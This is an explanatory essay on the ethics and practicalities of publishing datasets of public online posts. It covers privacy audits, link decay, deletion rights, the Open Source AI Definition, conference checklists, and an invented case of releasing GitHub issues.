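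Of the 168 documents, 112 included a physical address, and at least 11 of those were home addresses. Some included a disability, the result of a background check, or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The sample also contained credit cards, passports, driving licences and American social security numbers. Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring program misses at least 100 million faces in the full collection, although the creators had measured their face detector's recall at about 90%.

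The estimates are probably too low, because the keywords were in English and many real applicants have no public profile to match. Readers of the creators' documentation could learn that sensitive data were likely, but not that they included roughly a hundred thousand or more job applications. Without public access, Hong and colleagues would have needed the creators' permission to find that out.

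However, the release had already exposed the people the audit found. By then, people had downloaded the DataComp collections about 2.2 million times. The pictures were already on the web, but CommonPool's catalogue of links made them much easier to gather in bulk. The team needed to examine only one entry in a thousand, so an auditor with private access before release could have reached the same figures in time to act on them.

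Defenders of openness can answer that owners rarely invite such an auditor, and may choose a friendly one or suppress the report. A company that trains on a secret copy of the same pictures exposes the applicants to some of the same risks without their knowledge. Audits of public data can also lead to corrections. LAION-5B, an earlier collection of image links, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Its developers published a version without the detected links in August 2024.

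The CommonPool audit is good evidence that independent reviewers must be able to inspect a dataset, but much weaker evidence that everyone must be able to download it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their work may lead developers to disclose less for fear of legal trouble, though they note that many already disclosed very little.

### How a list of IDs decays

A dataset that only links to its contents can lose them over time. Every picture in CommonPool was available in March 2023, but 21.4% of the sampled links failed two years later. That is about 11% a year, although some failures may have been connection problems or sites blocking the download program.

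The best measurements for posts come from Twitter. Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, took a random sample of 3.48 million tweets from 2020 and tried to retrieve them in October 2021, and also tried to retrieve tweets on particular subjects. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (2017) covered 30 collections of tweets about events.

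| Material | Age when checked | Still available | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets from 2020 | 10 to 21 months | 61% | Elmas |
| Tweets about the iPhone 12 | About a year | 70% | Elmas |
| Tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory | Varied | 15% | Elmas |
| Tweets about 30 events | Up to four years | 80% on average, 65% at worst | *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* |
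| GitHub repositories listed since 2015 | Up to seven years | 62% | Kocetkov and colleagues |

The GitHub figure counts whole repositories (137.36 million out of 220.92 million), so it doesn't measure how often people delete individual comments from projects that are still online.

*This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) reports that tweets disappear fastest on the first day, and that the rate eventually falls to about 0.6% a month, or 7% a year. Waiting a few weeks before finalizing a list of IDs would therefore exclude many posts that people quickly regret. But a platform can also remove many posts at once. In January 2021 Twitter announced that it had suspended 70,000 accounts promoting QAnon, which helps explain why so few of those tweets were left.

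Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the missing posts differ from those that remain. The 2017 study found that the surviving text largely resembled the original. Elmas found that almost all the collections about controversial subjects leaned further towards the Democrats after retrieval, mainly because Twitter had suspended more accounts on the other side. The size of that shift is uncertain because the method could assign a political leaning to the accounts behind only about 15% of the tweets in the random sample. The two results are compatible because the earlier collections included events such as the Super Bowl, where there was less for a platform to remove, and because vocabulary can stay similar even when the mix of people posting changes.

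In a hypothetical case, a team publishes the IDs of 10,000 GitHub comments, 1,000 of which it has labelled hostile. If 10% of the remaining comments disappear each year, a second team can retrieve 7,290 of them after three years (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%). That is enough for most purposes if the losses are random, but maintainers tend to delete insults. If only 400 of those 7,290 comments are hostile, the second team will find a rate of 5.5% instead of 10%, and may wrongly accuse the first of exaggerating.

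Conversations become incomplete faster than single comments disappear. If each comment in a five-comment thread has an independent 73% chance of surviving, about 21% of such threads will still be complete. People often delete several comments together, so the actual share would be higher, but a study of how arguments develop would still lose far more data than a study of single remarks.

### Pushshift, Arctic Shift and the right to delete

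Elmas could count the missing tweets only because the Internet Archive had saved a 1% sample of Twitter's stream as people posted, and had kept tweets that users later deleted. The research therefore still used tweets from people who thought they had withdrawn them.

Reddit researchers have long relied on archives of the same kind. Pushshift, which Jason Baumgartner started in 2015, copied posts and comments soon after they appeared and offered them as monthly files and through a search service. Reddit cut off its access in 2023 and later allowed it back only as a tool for approved moderators. Arctic Shift, an independent project, has since provided researchers with downloadable files and a search service. Because both archives collect early, they can hold text that is no longer on Reddit.

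Some research is impossible without deleted posts, such as a study of what moderators remove. Elmas describes political trolls who delete all their tweets and reuse the account under a new identity. He also cites an earlier study of Chinese censors who removed calls for collective action within 24 hours. In both cases, a dataset that excluded all deleted posts would lack the evidence. A fixed copy also lets another team reproduce a result exactly, even years later.

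The same copy can harm people who had ordinary reasons for deleting something. Websites such as Unddit used Pushshift's data to show readers comments that had disappeared from a Reddit thread. If someone posted about an illness and later deleted the post, anyone with the thread's address could still read it. Pushshift accepted requests for removal from its search service, but the monthly files already in circulation still contained the text.

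If an archive honours deletions, its dataset will no longer match the one used in last year's paper, but if it ignores them, deleting a post has very little effect. Reddit marks whether an author deleted a post or a moderator removed it, so an archive could drop the posts that authors deleted and keep the ones that moderators removed for research on moderation. But moderators also remove posts that reveal someone's home address, and the person whose address was revealed has at least as strong a claim to deletion as an author who changed their mind.

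A less ambitious compromise is to publish the number of deleted records in each category with every new version. If 40 of 50 deleted comments were labeled "hostile", a second team will know from these counts why it finds a lower rate of hostile comments than the first team did. Exact reproduction is still impossible, but publishing the counts prevents the misunderstanding in the invented case and exposes nobody as long as the numbers are large enough.

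### Who has the data anyway

When researchers withhold a dataset, the platform still has the original data. Microsoft can study GitHub's discussions whether or not a university publishes them, and Google can pay Reddit for access that a doctoral student can't afford. Large companies can also collect public threads again whenever they need to. A norm against publication therefore disadvantages small teams most. It also leaves platforms in a good position to decide who examines their conduct.

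The same imbalance affects models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that outside researchers can't verify a developer's claims about a model's safety or fully understand its behaviour without access to the training data and the later stages of training. On this view, companies that have already used people's posts can use privacy as an excuse to stop others from checking how they used them.

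The opposing view is that platforms are responsible for unequal access, and that the people who wrote the posts shouldn't bear the burden of correcting it. Publishing Noor's issue neither takes it away from Microsoft nor reserves it for universities. LAION's creators intended their image collection for research and advised against using it in products without careful study, yet Hong and colleagues note that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen were all trained on parts of it. Large companies have the most computing power, so they may gain the most from a free corpus.

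Publishing data carelessly may also leave researchers with less to study. Vidoni and Díaz Ferreyra warn that developers who fear being traced may stop contributing to public projects, ask for their repositories to be withdrawn, or choose licences that limit research. They don't measure how often this happens.

Unequal access seems a good reason to let many more researchers inspect sensitive text under controlled conditions. That would help them rerun experiments, audit datasets and check whether test questions leaked into training data. It would help less if a small laboratory wants to train a competing model, which requires a copy it can keep. The case for publishing the data for that purpose is strongest when the text contains little about anyone or the people who wrote it have agreed to its release.

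### The Open Source AI Definition

The open-source movement has split over whether a model can be open while its training data stay private. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, approved a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the model's parameters and the code for training it and preparing its data. For the data themselves, it requires enough information for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system" (quoted in BigDATAwire, 2024).

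The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a page of answers to common questions, divides training data into four classes.

| Class | What it covers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, change and share | Share the data |
| Public | Data that others can inspect while it stays online | Say exactly where to get it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, sometimes for a fee | Say exactly where to get it |
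| Unshareable and nonpublic | Data with an explainable reason for secrecy, such as personal information | Describe what it is, how the developer collected it and its characteristics |

Noor's issue contains personal information, but it seems to belong to the public class because anyone can open the page. If so, the developer would have to tell readers where to find it, which amounts to publishing an ID list. OSI acknowledges that such data degrade as links disappear.

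OSI allows developers to withhold training data mainly because it wants open AI to exist in fields like medicine, where patients may agree to let their records be used for training but not published. A hospital could take the released model and code, follow the description of the original records, and continue training on its own patients' data. OSI also points out that copyright law often lets developers train on material they may not redistribute. It argues that if open models could use only freely shareable data, they would be limited to a tiny niche, while proprietary models could use everything else.

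Critics reply that OSI has lowered the standard to let more models pass. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on OSI's own forum, objects that OSI portrays people as extremists for asking for what the software definition has required for decades. In April 2025, a member of Debian, the project behind a widely used free operating system, proposed that models released without their original training data or training program should not count as free software. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists eight supporters and shows that the proposer withdrew the proposal. A rival draft held that training data are not source code, and a message on Debian's mailing list (2025) described that draft as better suited to models whose data nobody can legally distribute.

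Much of the dispute is about what someone needs to modify a model. The software definition requires a program to be released in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. OSI says that people usually modify a model by training its existing parameters further, for which they need the parameters and code more than the original data. That is a fair description of common practice, so having the parameters and code largely makes up for the missing data for people who want to build on a model. It does little for an auditor looking for personal information, or for someone checking whether a test leaked into training, because a description of ten million threads doesn't show what any of them says. OSI replies that its definition allows full transparency without requiring it, and that others are free to set stricter standards.

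Other critics dislike the whole project. FOSS Force (2025) interviewed Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, and Amanda Brock, head of the British organisation OpenUK, about a year after the release. Perens said companies were still calling models open source when they were not, which the definition was supposed to prevent. Brock would rather define openness separately for software, data and models, since different legal rights apply to each.

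People interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warned that requiring full release would be a problem for models trained on sensitive, personal or copyrighted data.

By 2026, OSI's definition had become an influential reference point but not an agreed one, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026). *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which introduces a model called Soofi S, describes stricter European proposals that would require developers to be able to redistribute every token of training data. Soofi S meets OSI's definition, and other teams can rebuild about 99% of its training mixture from public sources. But a commercial licence prevents its developers from redistributing the text of one source, and they publish only statistics about it. That source alone would disqualify the model under the stricter proposals.

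The Open Source Initiative (OSI) scheduled the first of a series of meetings about the definition for 21 October 2026 in Raleigh, North Carolina, and its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) confirmed in November that the meeting had taken place. Version 1.0 of the definition is still current, so a developer can keep personal data private and still call the model open source by OSI's standard.

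## How can a team reach a decision, and what will reviewers ask?

A developer can keep personal data private and still meet the standard definition of open-source AI, so a team needs other grounds for deciding what to publish. The team also has to defend its decision to an ethics board, which will want to know how it protects the people in the data, and to conference reviewers, who will want to check the results. Both usually start from principles older than today's language models.

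### The Menlo Report and the internet research guidelines

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the ethics of medical and behavioural research to research on computers and networks. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement on research with human subjects, and adds a fourth on law and the public interest.

| Principle | Meaning | In a collection of GitHub issues |
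|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | People take part voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to; researchers also consider people whom the work affects indirectly | Noor Visser never agreed to take part, and Tomas Dekker never even posted |
| Beneficence | Researchers increase the benefits, reduce the harms and compare the two | A team drops every field that its study doesn't need |
| Justice | The burdens and benefits fall fairly on different groups | Researchers don't keep returning to the same few popular projects |
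| Respect for law and public interest | Researchers obey the law, explain their methods and answer for the results | A team checks the platform's terms and publishes a contact address |

Researchers who follow the Menlo Report begin by listing everyone with a stake in the work, including people who might misuse it. The list can be longer than expected. For example, a study that ranks a project's contributors may affect a company by revealing that it does much less of the work than its marketing suggests.

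The Association of Internet Researchers, an academic society, takes a looser approach in its guidelines, most recently revised in 2020. It treats ethics as a series of decisions made throughout a project, and accepts that careful researchers may reach different answers. According to the guidelines, researchers in continental Europe and Scandinavia tend to reason from duties and rights, while those in Britain and the United States give more weight to consequences.

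For studies too large to ask everyone for consent, the guidelines mention the option of waiting to ask until the team knows whose words it will publish. A team that quotes 12 people can then write to those 12. This works well for a paper with a few quotations but helps little with a published dataset, which contains everyone's words.

### How software researchers have applied them

In a study published in 2022, two computer scientists at University College London applied both frameworks to research on software repositories. They distinguished code, which a programmer deliberately publishes by attaching a licence, from bug reports and review comments, most of which are public only because of where people wrote them. They treated the name on a commit as a special case and compared it to the byline of an academic paper. Researchers can reasonably use the name to find or credit the code, but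 using it to study the programmer needs a separate justification.

Two of their examples show that the need for ethics approval can depend on how the data will be used. The first was a public dataset of 48,975 code reviews. Its makers replaced names with random pseudonyms, masked email addresses in the discussions and let people opt out. Under the university's rules at the time, the makers didn't have to apply to the ethics committee. A student project later used reviews from some of the same communities to suggest reviewers for new code changes. It had to track what each person had written and reviewed, so it needed the committee's approval. The profiles stayed private, and only overall accuracy figures for each software project were suitable for release.

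The two researchers also looked at how often papers in their field discussed ethics. Of 141 papers written for the field's annual data-mining challenge between 2006 and 2021, only one did. Of 112 papers that presented datasets at the same conference from 2014 to 2021, 14 did, and some of these said only that the data contained no usernames or email addresses. Page limits discourage authors from discussing ethics, so some of the other teams may have thought carefully about the people in their data, but readers could not check that thinking or learn from it. More recently, *Teaching Mining Software Repositories* (Codabux, Fard and colleagues, 2025) included ethical considerations among its four learning objectives for students.

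### Why ethics boards often exempt public data

American rules mainly protect private information, so an institutional review board (IRB), the ethics board at an American university, may decide that the rules don't apply to public posts. A separate exemption covers the reuse of identifiable information that is publicly available. This reasoning is sensible up to a point, because the rules grew out of experiments that could injure people, and a team that reads old posts does nothing directly to the people who wrote them.

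University College London has a broader policy that covers any study of data derived from living people, though a head of department can exempt low-risk projects from full review.

An exemption means that the project, as the team described it, doesn't need full review. It doesn't grant copyright permission or override a platform's terms, and it may not cover publication if the application described only an analysis. Under American rules, boards should also exclude the long-range effects of applying a study's findings from the research risks they consider, so they may give little thought to what strangers could do with a downloaded dataset.

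The analysis can also create risks that the posts didn't have. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, the Reddit study whose ethics review treated its material as low-risk, used a language model to label 82,373 authors as students or faculty. Profiling individuals was the reason the London student project went to the ethics committee. A team should therefore tell its board which labels it will add and which files it will publish, and return to the board if either changes.

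Boards may also need help with the technical side. The London researchers surveyed 17 people in their field. Six had applied to an ethics board, and none of them felt the board understood the problems with repository data. The survey is far too small to describe boards in general, but a team is more likely to get useful advice if its application explains how easily a search engine can find an "anonymous" bug report.

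### What conferences require

Conferences ask authors to share their data and to protect the people in it. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required a 16-question checklist with every paper in 2026, and the organisers reject papers without one before review. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for language technology conferences, has a longer form. ICWSM, the social media conference that received the Discord Unveiled paper, has a mandatory ethics checklist that doesn't count towards the page limit, according to AAAI Press. USENIX Security and ICSE, leading conferences on computer security and software engineering, have their own open-science policies.

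| Venue | Sharing | People in the data | When authors may withhold data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main track | Authors give others a reasonable way to check the results | Authors minimise personal details, and obtain consent or explain why they couldn't | When they give a reason |
| NeurIPS, evaluations and datasets track | Reviewers can open a new dataset at submission, and everyone can by the time the final paper is due | The same rules | Part of a test set can stay private; gated access is possible in exceptional cases |
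| ACL conferences | Authors state the licence and terms of whatever they release | Authors report how they looked for identifying details, and whether an ethics board approved or exempted the work | When they justify answering "no" |
| ICWSM | Authors explain how others can find and reuse a new dataset | Authors discuss consent and personal information | Access can be conditional if the conditions are clear |
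| USENIX Security | Sharing is the default | Authors include an analysis of the ethics | When they justify it in detail |
| ICSE | Sharing is the default | Authors follow the publisher's policy on human participants | When they explain why |

The NeurIPS code of ethics applies to public as well as private data. Under the code, authors should also not use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. A team with an old copy of Discord Unveiled would have to find out whether the suspension of the dataset's downloads counts as a withdrawal. NeurIPS can investigate a breach even after publication, and its handbook lists revoking a paper's publication status among the penalties.

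At NeurIPS, the release rules for a collection depend on the track. A team whose main contribution is a model can keep the training threads private and explain why. If the main contribution is the collection itself, the call for dataset papers requires open access, and reviewers must be able to get the data without asking the authors personally.

NeurIPS (2026) permits gated access in the datasets track only when the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical records. Access must also follow an established procedure that is open to much of the public, is quick and will last for many years. NeurIPS gives the example of PhysioNet, a medical archive that admits people who learn how to handle such data and agree to the rules. Authors who restrict access for other reasons risk rejection without review. The rule has a good purpose, because researchers could otherwise claim credit for a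 dataset while keeping rivals from using it. But a secure archive that admits only people whose universities sign an agreement might well fail these conditions, although it protects forum users much better than a public download does.

The rules can also make a dataset public before anyone has reviewed it. According to the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, authors who use Hugging Face must make their dataset public when they submit. Harvard Dataverse and Kaggle, which are also approved, let authors send reviewers a private link instead. In 2026, authors submitted by 6 May and learned the decision on 24 September, so a dataset on Hugging Face would have been public for 20 weeks by then. According to NeurIPS (2026), ethics reviewers step in mainly when the programme committee flags a concern, and the main reviews alone decide acceptance. A team with any doubts about its redaction should use a private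 link.

Since 2026, the NeurIPS datasets track has also required authors to describe limitations, biases and personal or sensitive information in a machine-readable file (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues point out that people usually create this file by uploading the data to a public platform, which a team with restricted data can't do. The conference's guidelines mention an experimental tool that creates the file on the team's own computer.

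The ACL form is the most useful for forum text. Authors who use scraped text without consent have to justify their legal basis, and if a web search can still identify the speakers, they must discuss the possible harms and how they will reduce them. However, the guidance gives one-way hashes as an example of anonymisation but omits the secret key they need, so a team could answer "yes" in good faith and leave its users easy to identify.

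ICML, another large machine-learning conference, expects evidence that an ethics board approved or exempted research with human subjects. Under its guidance, authors whose data include personal details should make reasonable efforts to keep people from being identifiable in the published work.

### Datasheets and the rules of hosting sites

Many of these forms build on the datasheet for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what is in it, how they collected and processed it, which uses suit it and who will maintain it. They also state whether the people whose data it contains knew about the collection, whether they consented and how they can withdraw. NeurIPS (2021) drew partly on datasheets when it introduced its checklist.

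A datasheet only describes a dataset, so a team can complete one truthfully even if it has to report that nobody knew about the collection and nobody can withdraw from it. A datasheet is most useful when the team fills it in before collecting any data, because the team can still change its plan if an answer is embarrassing.

Hosting sites add rules but mostly rely on the uploader to follow them. Hugging Face takes complaints about personal data but doesn't read every dataset before it goes online. Zenodo, the archive that hosted Discord Unveiled, makes uploaders responsible for privacy and copyright. It can restrict access to the files while keeping their description public, and it gives each version a permanent identifier. If the files are withdrawn, a notice explaining why stays at the same address, which avoids the confusion that Peng and colleagues found around withdrawn image datasets.

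### Do checklists change what authors do?

The evidence is thin, and it is stronger on sharing than on privacy. Joelle Pineau and colleagues reported that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. The conference introduced both a reproducibility checklist and a policy encouraging authors to submit code that year, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the checklist.

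Ethics requirements have had less visible effects. Badampudi looked at seven articles from 2016 and 2017 that should have involved informed consent. They all appeared in a software engineering journal that required authors to discuss ethics, but only two of the articles did. A more recent review of 49 NeurIPS papers published since 2020 found that authors often discussed the wider effects of their work but left out their datasets and annotations.

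*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes an experiment in which the conference offered authors an AI assistant that checked their answers before submission in 2024. More than 70% of the authors who responded to a survey found it useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or their answers. Those authors had volunteered, and their stated intentions are weaker evidence than changes to a dataset would be. In the experiment, authors could also improve the assistant's verdict by inventing justifications.

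A checklist can also miss the people in the data altogether. In *NINJA*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to find the code responsible for a reported software fault. They answered "not applicable" to the NeurIPS questions about human subjects and ethics approval. That is a natural answer for a study of code that uses existing public data, but it means authors can use thousands of bug reports without having to consider the people who wrote them.

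Since EMNLP 2025, ACL conferences have published the completed Responsible NLP checklists of accepted papers as appendices. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), ACL Rolling Review hopes that authors will think harder about answers that everyone can see. At the least, readers can now compare what a team promised with what it released.

### An invented case: 50,000 issues and a Discord channel

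Suppose three researchers at a Dutch university want to train a model that sorts bug reports into 12 types, so that a report about file permissions reaches someone who understands them. They plan to use 50,000 GitHub issues from openly licensed projects, including Noor's, and three years of logs from one project's Discord help channel, where about 6,000 people have asked questions. All the results below are invented.

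They start with the purpose and write down the two claims they want the paper to make: the model sorts about 84% of new reports correctly, and training on chat logs helps it with informal ones. A report's type depends mostly on its opening post, so they decide not to collect replies. This means they don't have to judge rowanb's remark about Tomas. They also leave out usernames and account IDs, and keep only the year of each post.

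Next, the researchers consider what people expect. People who report a fault want others to sort and fix it, so training this model on their reports probably respects the norms of the setting, as contextual integrity requires. Publishing the reports for any use is harder to defend. The researchers also ask the Discord channel's moderators, who think members would accept the model but object to a public file of their messages.

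To estimate how much sensitive content there is, two of the researchers read 600 random issues and find nine (1.5%) with health details, accusations or similar material. This suggests about 750 such issues in the full collection, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 400 to 1,400. The two researchers also read 600 questions in the Discord channel, without copying them, and find 48 (8%) that are sensitive.

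Releasing the GitHub data is legally workable. The university can rely on research in the public interest as its basis for using the personal data that remain after redaction, publish a notice about the project, and reasonably argue that the projects' licences apply to issues. GitHub's research policy covers only non-personal information, which is another reason to redact.

The Discord plan fails at this stage because the moderators can't waive Discord's rules on scraping and training. The researchers write to Discord, receive no reply and abandon the logs.

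The team finds a smaller substitute. The moderators post an invitation, and 140 members send in 900 of their own questions. That is too few for training, but enough to measure the model's accuracy on informal reports to within about three percentage points. The team can no longer claim that chat logs improve training, but they can still report how well a model trained on GitHub issues handles chat.

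### Testing the issues before release

The researchers redact the 50,000 issues and flag 2,000 whose text still mentions an employer, town, job or illness. Noor's is one of them. They then give 150 flagged and 150 unflagged issues to an AI agent with web search and ask it to identify who wrote each one. They block GitHub and known copies of its pages to measure what can be learned from the text alone. They have cleared the test with their ethics board, since it creates new personal information, and they delete the agent's guesses afterwards.

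The agent correctly names the writers of 21 flagged issues, or 14%. At that rate, releasing all 2,000 would expose about 280 people. The researchers can confirm a guess only when the writer's profile shows a real name, so the true number may be higher.

It names nobody from the unflagged issues, but some people in them could still be identifiable. When a test of n random cases finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 150 cases, that is 2%, or 960 of the 48,000 unflagged issues. To lower the limit to 48 issues, the team would have to test 3,000 and again find nothing. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, this would cost $3,000 to $12,000, which may be too much for a small project but is modest for a company planning to release millions of threads.

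The team removes the 2,000 flagged issues. The model's accuracy falls only from 84.0% to 83.8%, so keeping them would have exposed people for almost no scientific gain. The team doesn't publish a list of the removed issues, because the list would lead readers straight to the most revealing ones.

When the researchers repeat the test with GitHub unblocked, the agent finds the original page, and with it the username, for 270 of the 300 issues.

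### Choosing the least revealing release

The team now works out which files a reader would need to check each claim.

| What a reader may want to check | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| Whether the model sorts GitHub reports as well as the paper claims | The redacted text and labels of 5,000 test issues, with the model's answers |
| Whether the training data contained questions from some other test | Repository names and issue numbers for the 43,000 training issues |
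| Whether the method works on a new collection | The collection and training code |
| Whether the model copes with chat | The 900 volunteered questions, if their authors agreed to publication; otherwise the scores for each type |

None of these checks requires the text of the 43,000 training issues, so the team publishes only the repository names, issue numbers and labels for those, along with the text of the 5,000 test issues. This also makes it practical for a person to check the published text. At a minute per issue, reading the test set takes about 83 hours, while reading all 48,000 issues would take 800.

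The researchers need to decide separately whether to release the model. If it outputs only one of 12 types, an ordinary user can't make it reproduce a log. But someone with the full weights of a language model adapted for the task might still recover memorised text, so the researchers try to extract some themselves before publishing the weights.

Their choice of venue depends on this release. They could submit the paper to the NeurIPS main track or to ICSE and explain why they are withholding the training text. In the NeurIPS datasets track, they would have to present the 5,000 public test issues as the main contribution.

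The team also decides how people can opt out of the dataset. It announces the release on the projects' pages 60 days in advance and accepts removal requests by email, so that Tomas can object without a GitHub account or a public post. It removes a thread from the current version within a month and tells everyone who registered to receive updates. With each new version, it publishes a count of removed issues by type.

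An end date is harder to reconcile with conference rules, because NeurIPS expects new datasets to remain available long term. The researchers set different dates for different files. They will destroy their raw collection two years after publication, by which time most questions about the paper should have arrived. After five years they will review whether anyone still needs the public test set, and if they withdraw it, they will post a notice explaining why.

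### Where an open team and a cautious team would part

Another team might work through the same case and publish more, and another might publish less.

| Decision | A team that favours openness | A team that favours caution |
|---|---|---|
| Discord logs | Leaves them out | Leaves them out |
| 2,000 flagged issues | Leaves them out | Leaves them out |
| 43,000 training issues | Publishes the redacted text | Publishes issue numbers and labels |
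| 5,000 test issues | Publishes the redacted text | Keeps the text in a secure archive |
| Model | Publishes the weights | Lets people use it through a website |
| Issues that their authors later delete | Removes them on request | Checks GitHub every month and removes them without waiting for a request |

The two teams agree about the law and the test results, but disagree about what follows from the 270 original pages that the agent found. The open team concludes from those pages that the release adds little risk, because anyone can already look up who wrote an issue. Publishing the text would also let a student train a better model without spending weeks collecting data, and would help researchers with questions that nobody has thought of yet.

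The cautious team replies that someone who posts has some control over the original page but none over the copies. The teams therefore disagree about whether people should be able to withdraw what they posted in public, even when this makes research harder to repeat.

The two teams might disagree less if they knew how many of the 48,000 issues disappear within a year. If 48 do, the cautious team is restricting a useful dataset to protect very few people. If 4,800 do, the open team can hardly claim that its copy adds nothing to what is already online. The researchers won't know the figure before their first release, but they can add the training text later, and they can't recall it once it is published. Since their paper's claims don't depend on publishing that text, they have a good reason to wait.
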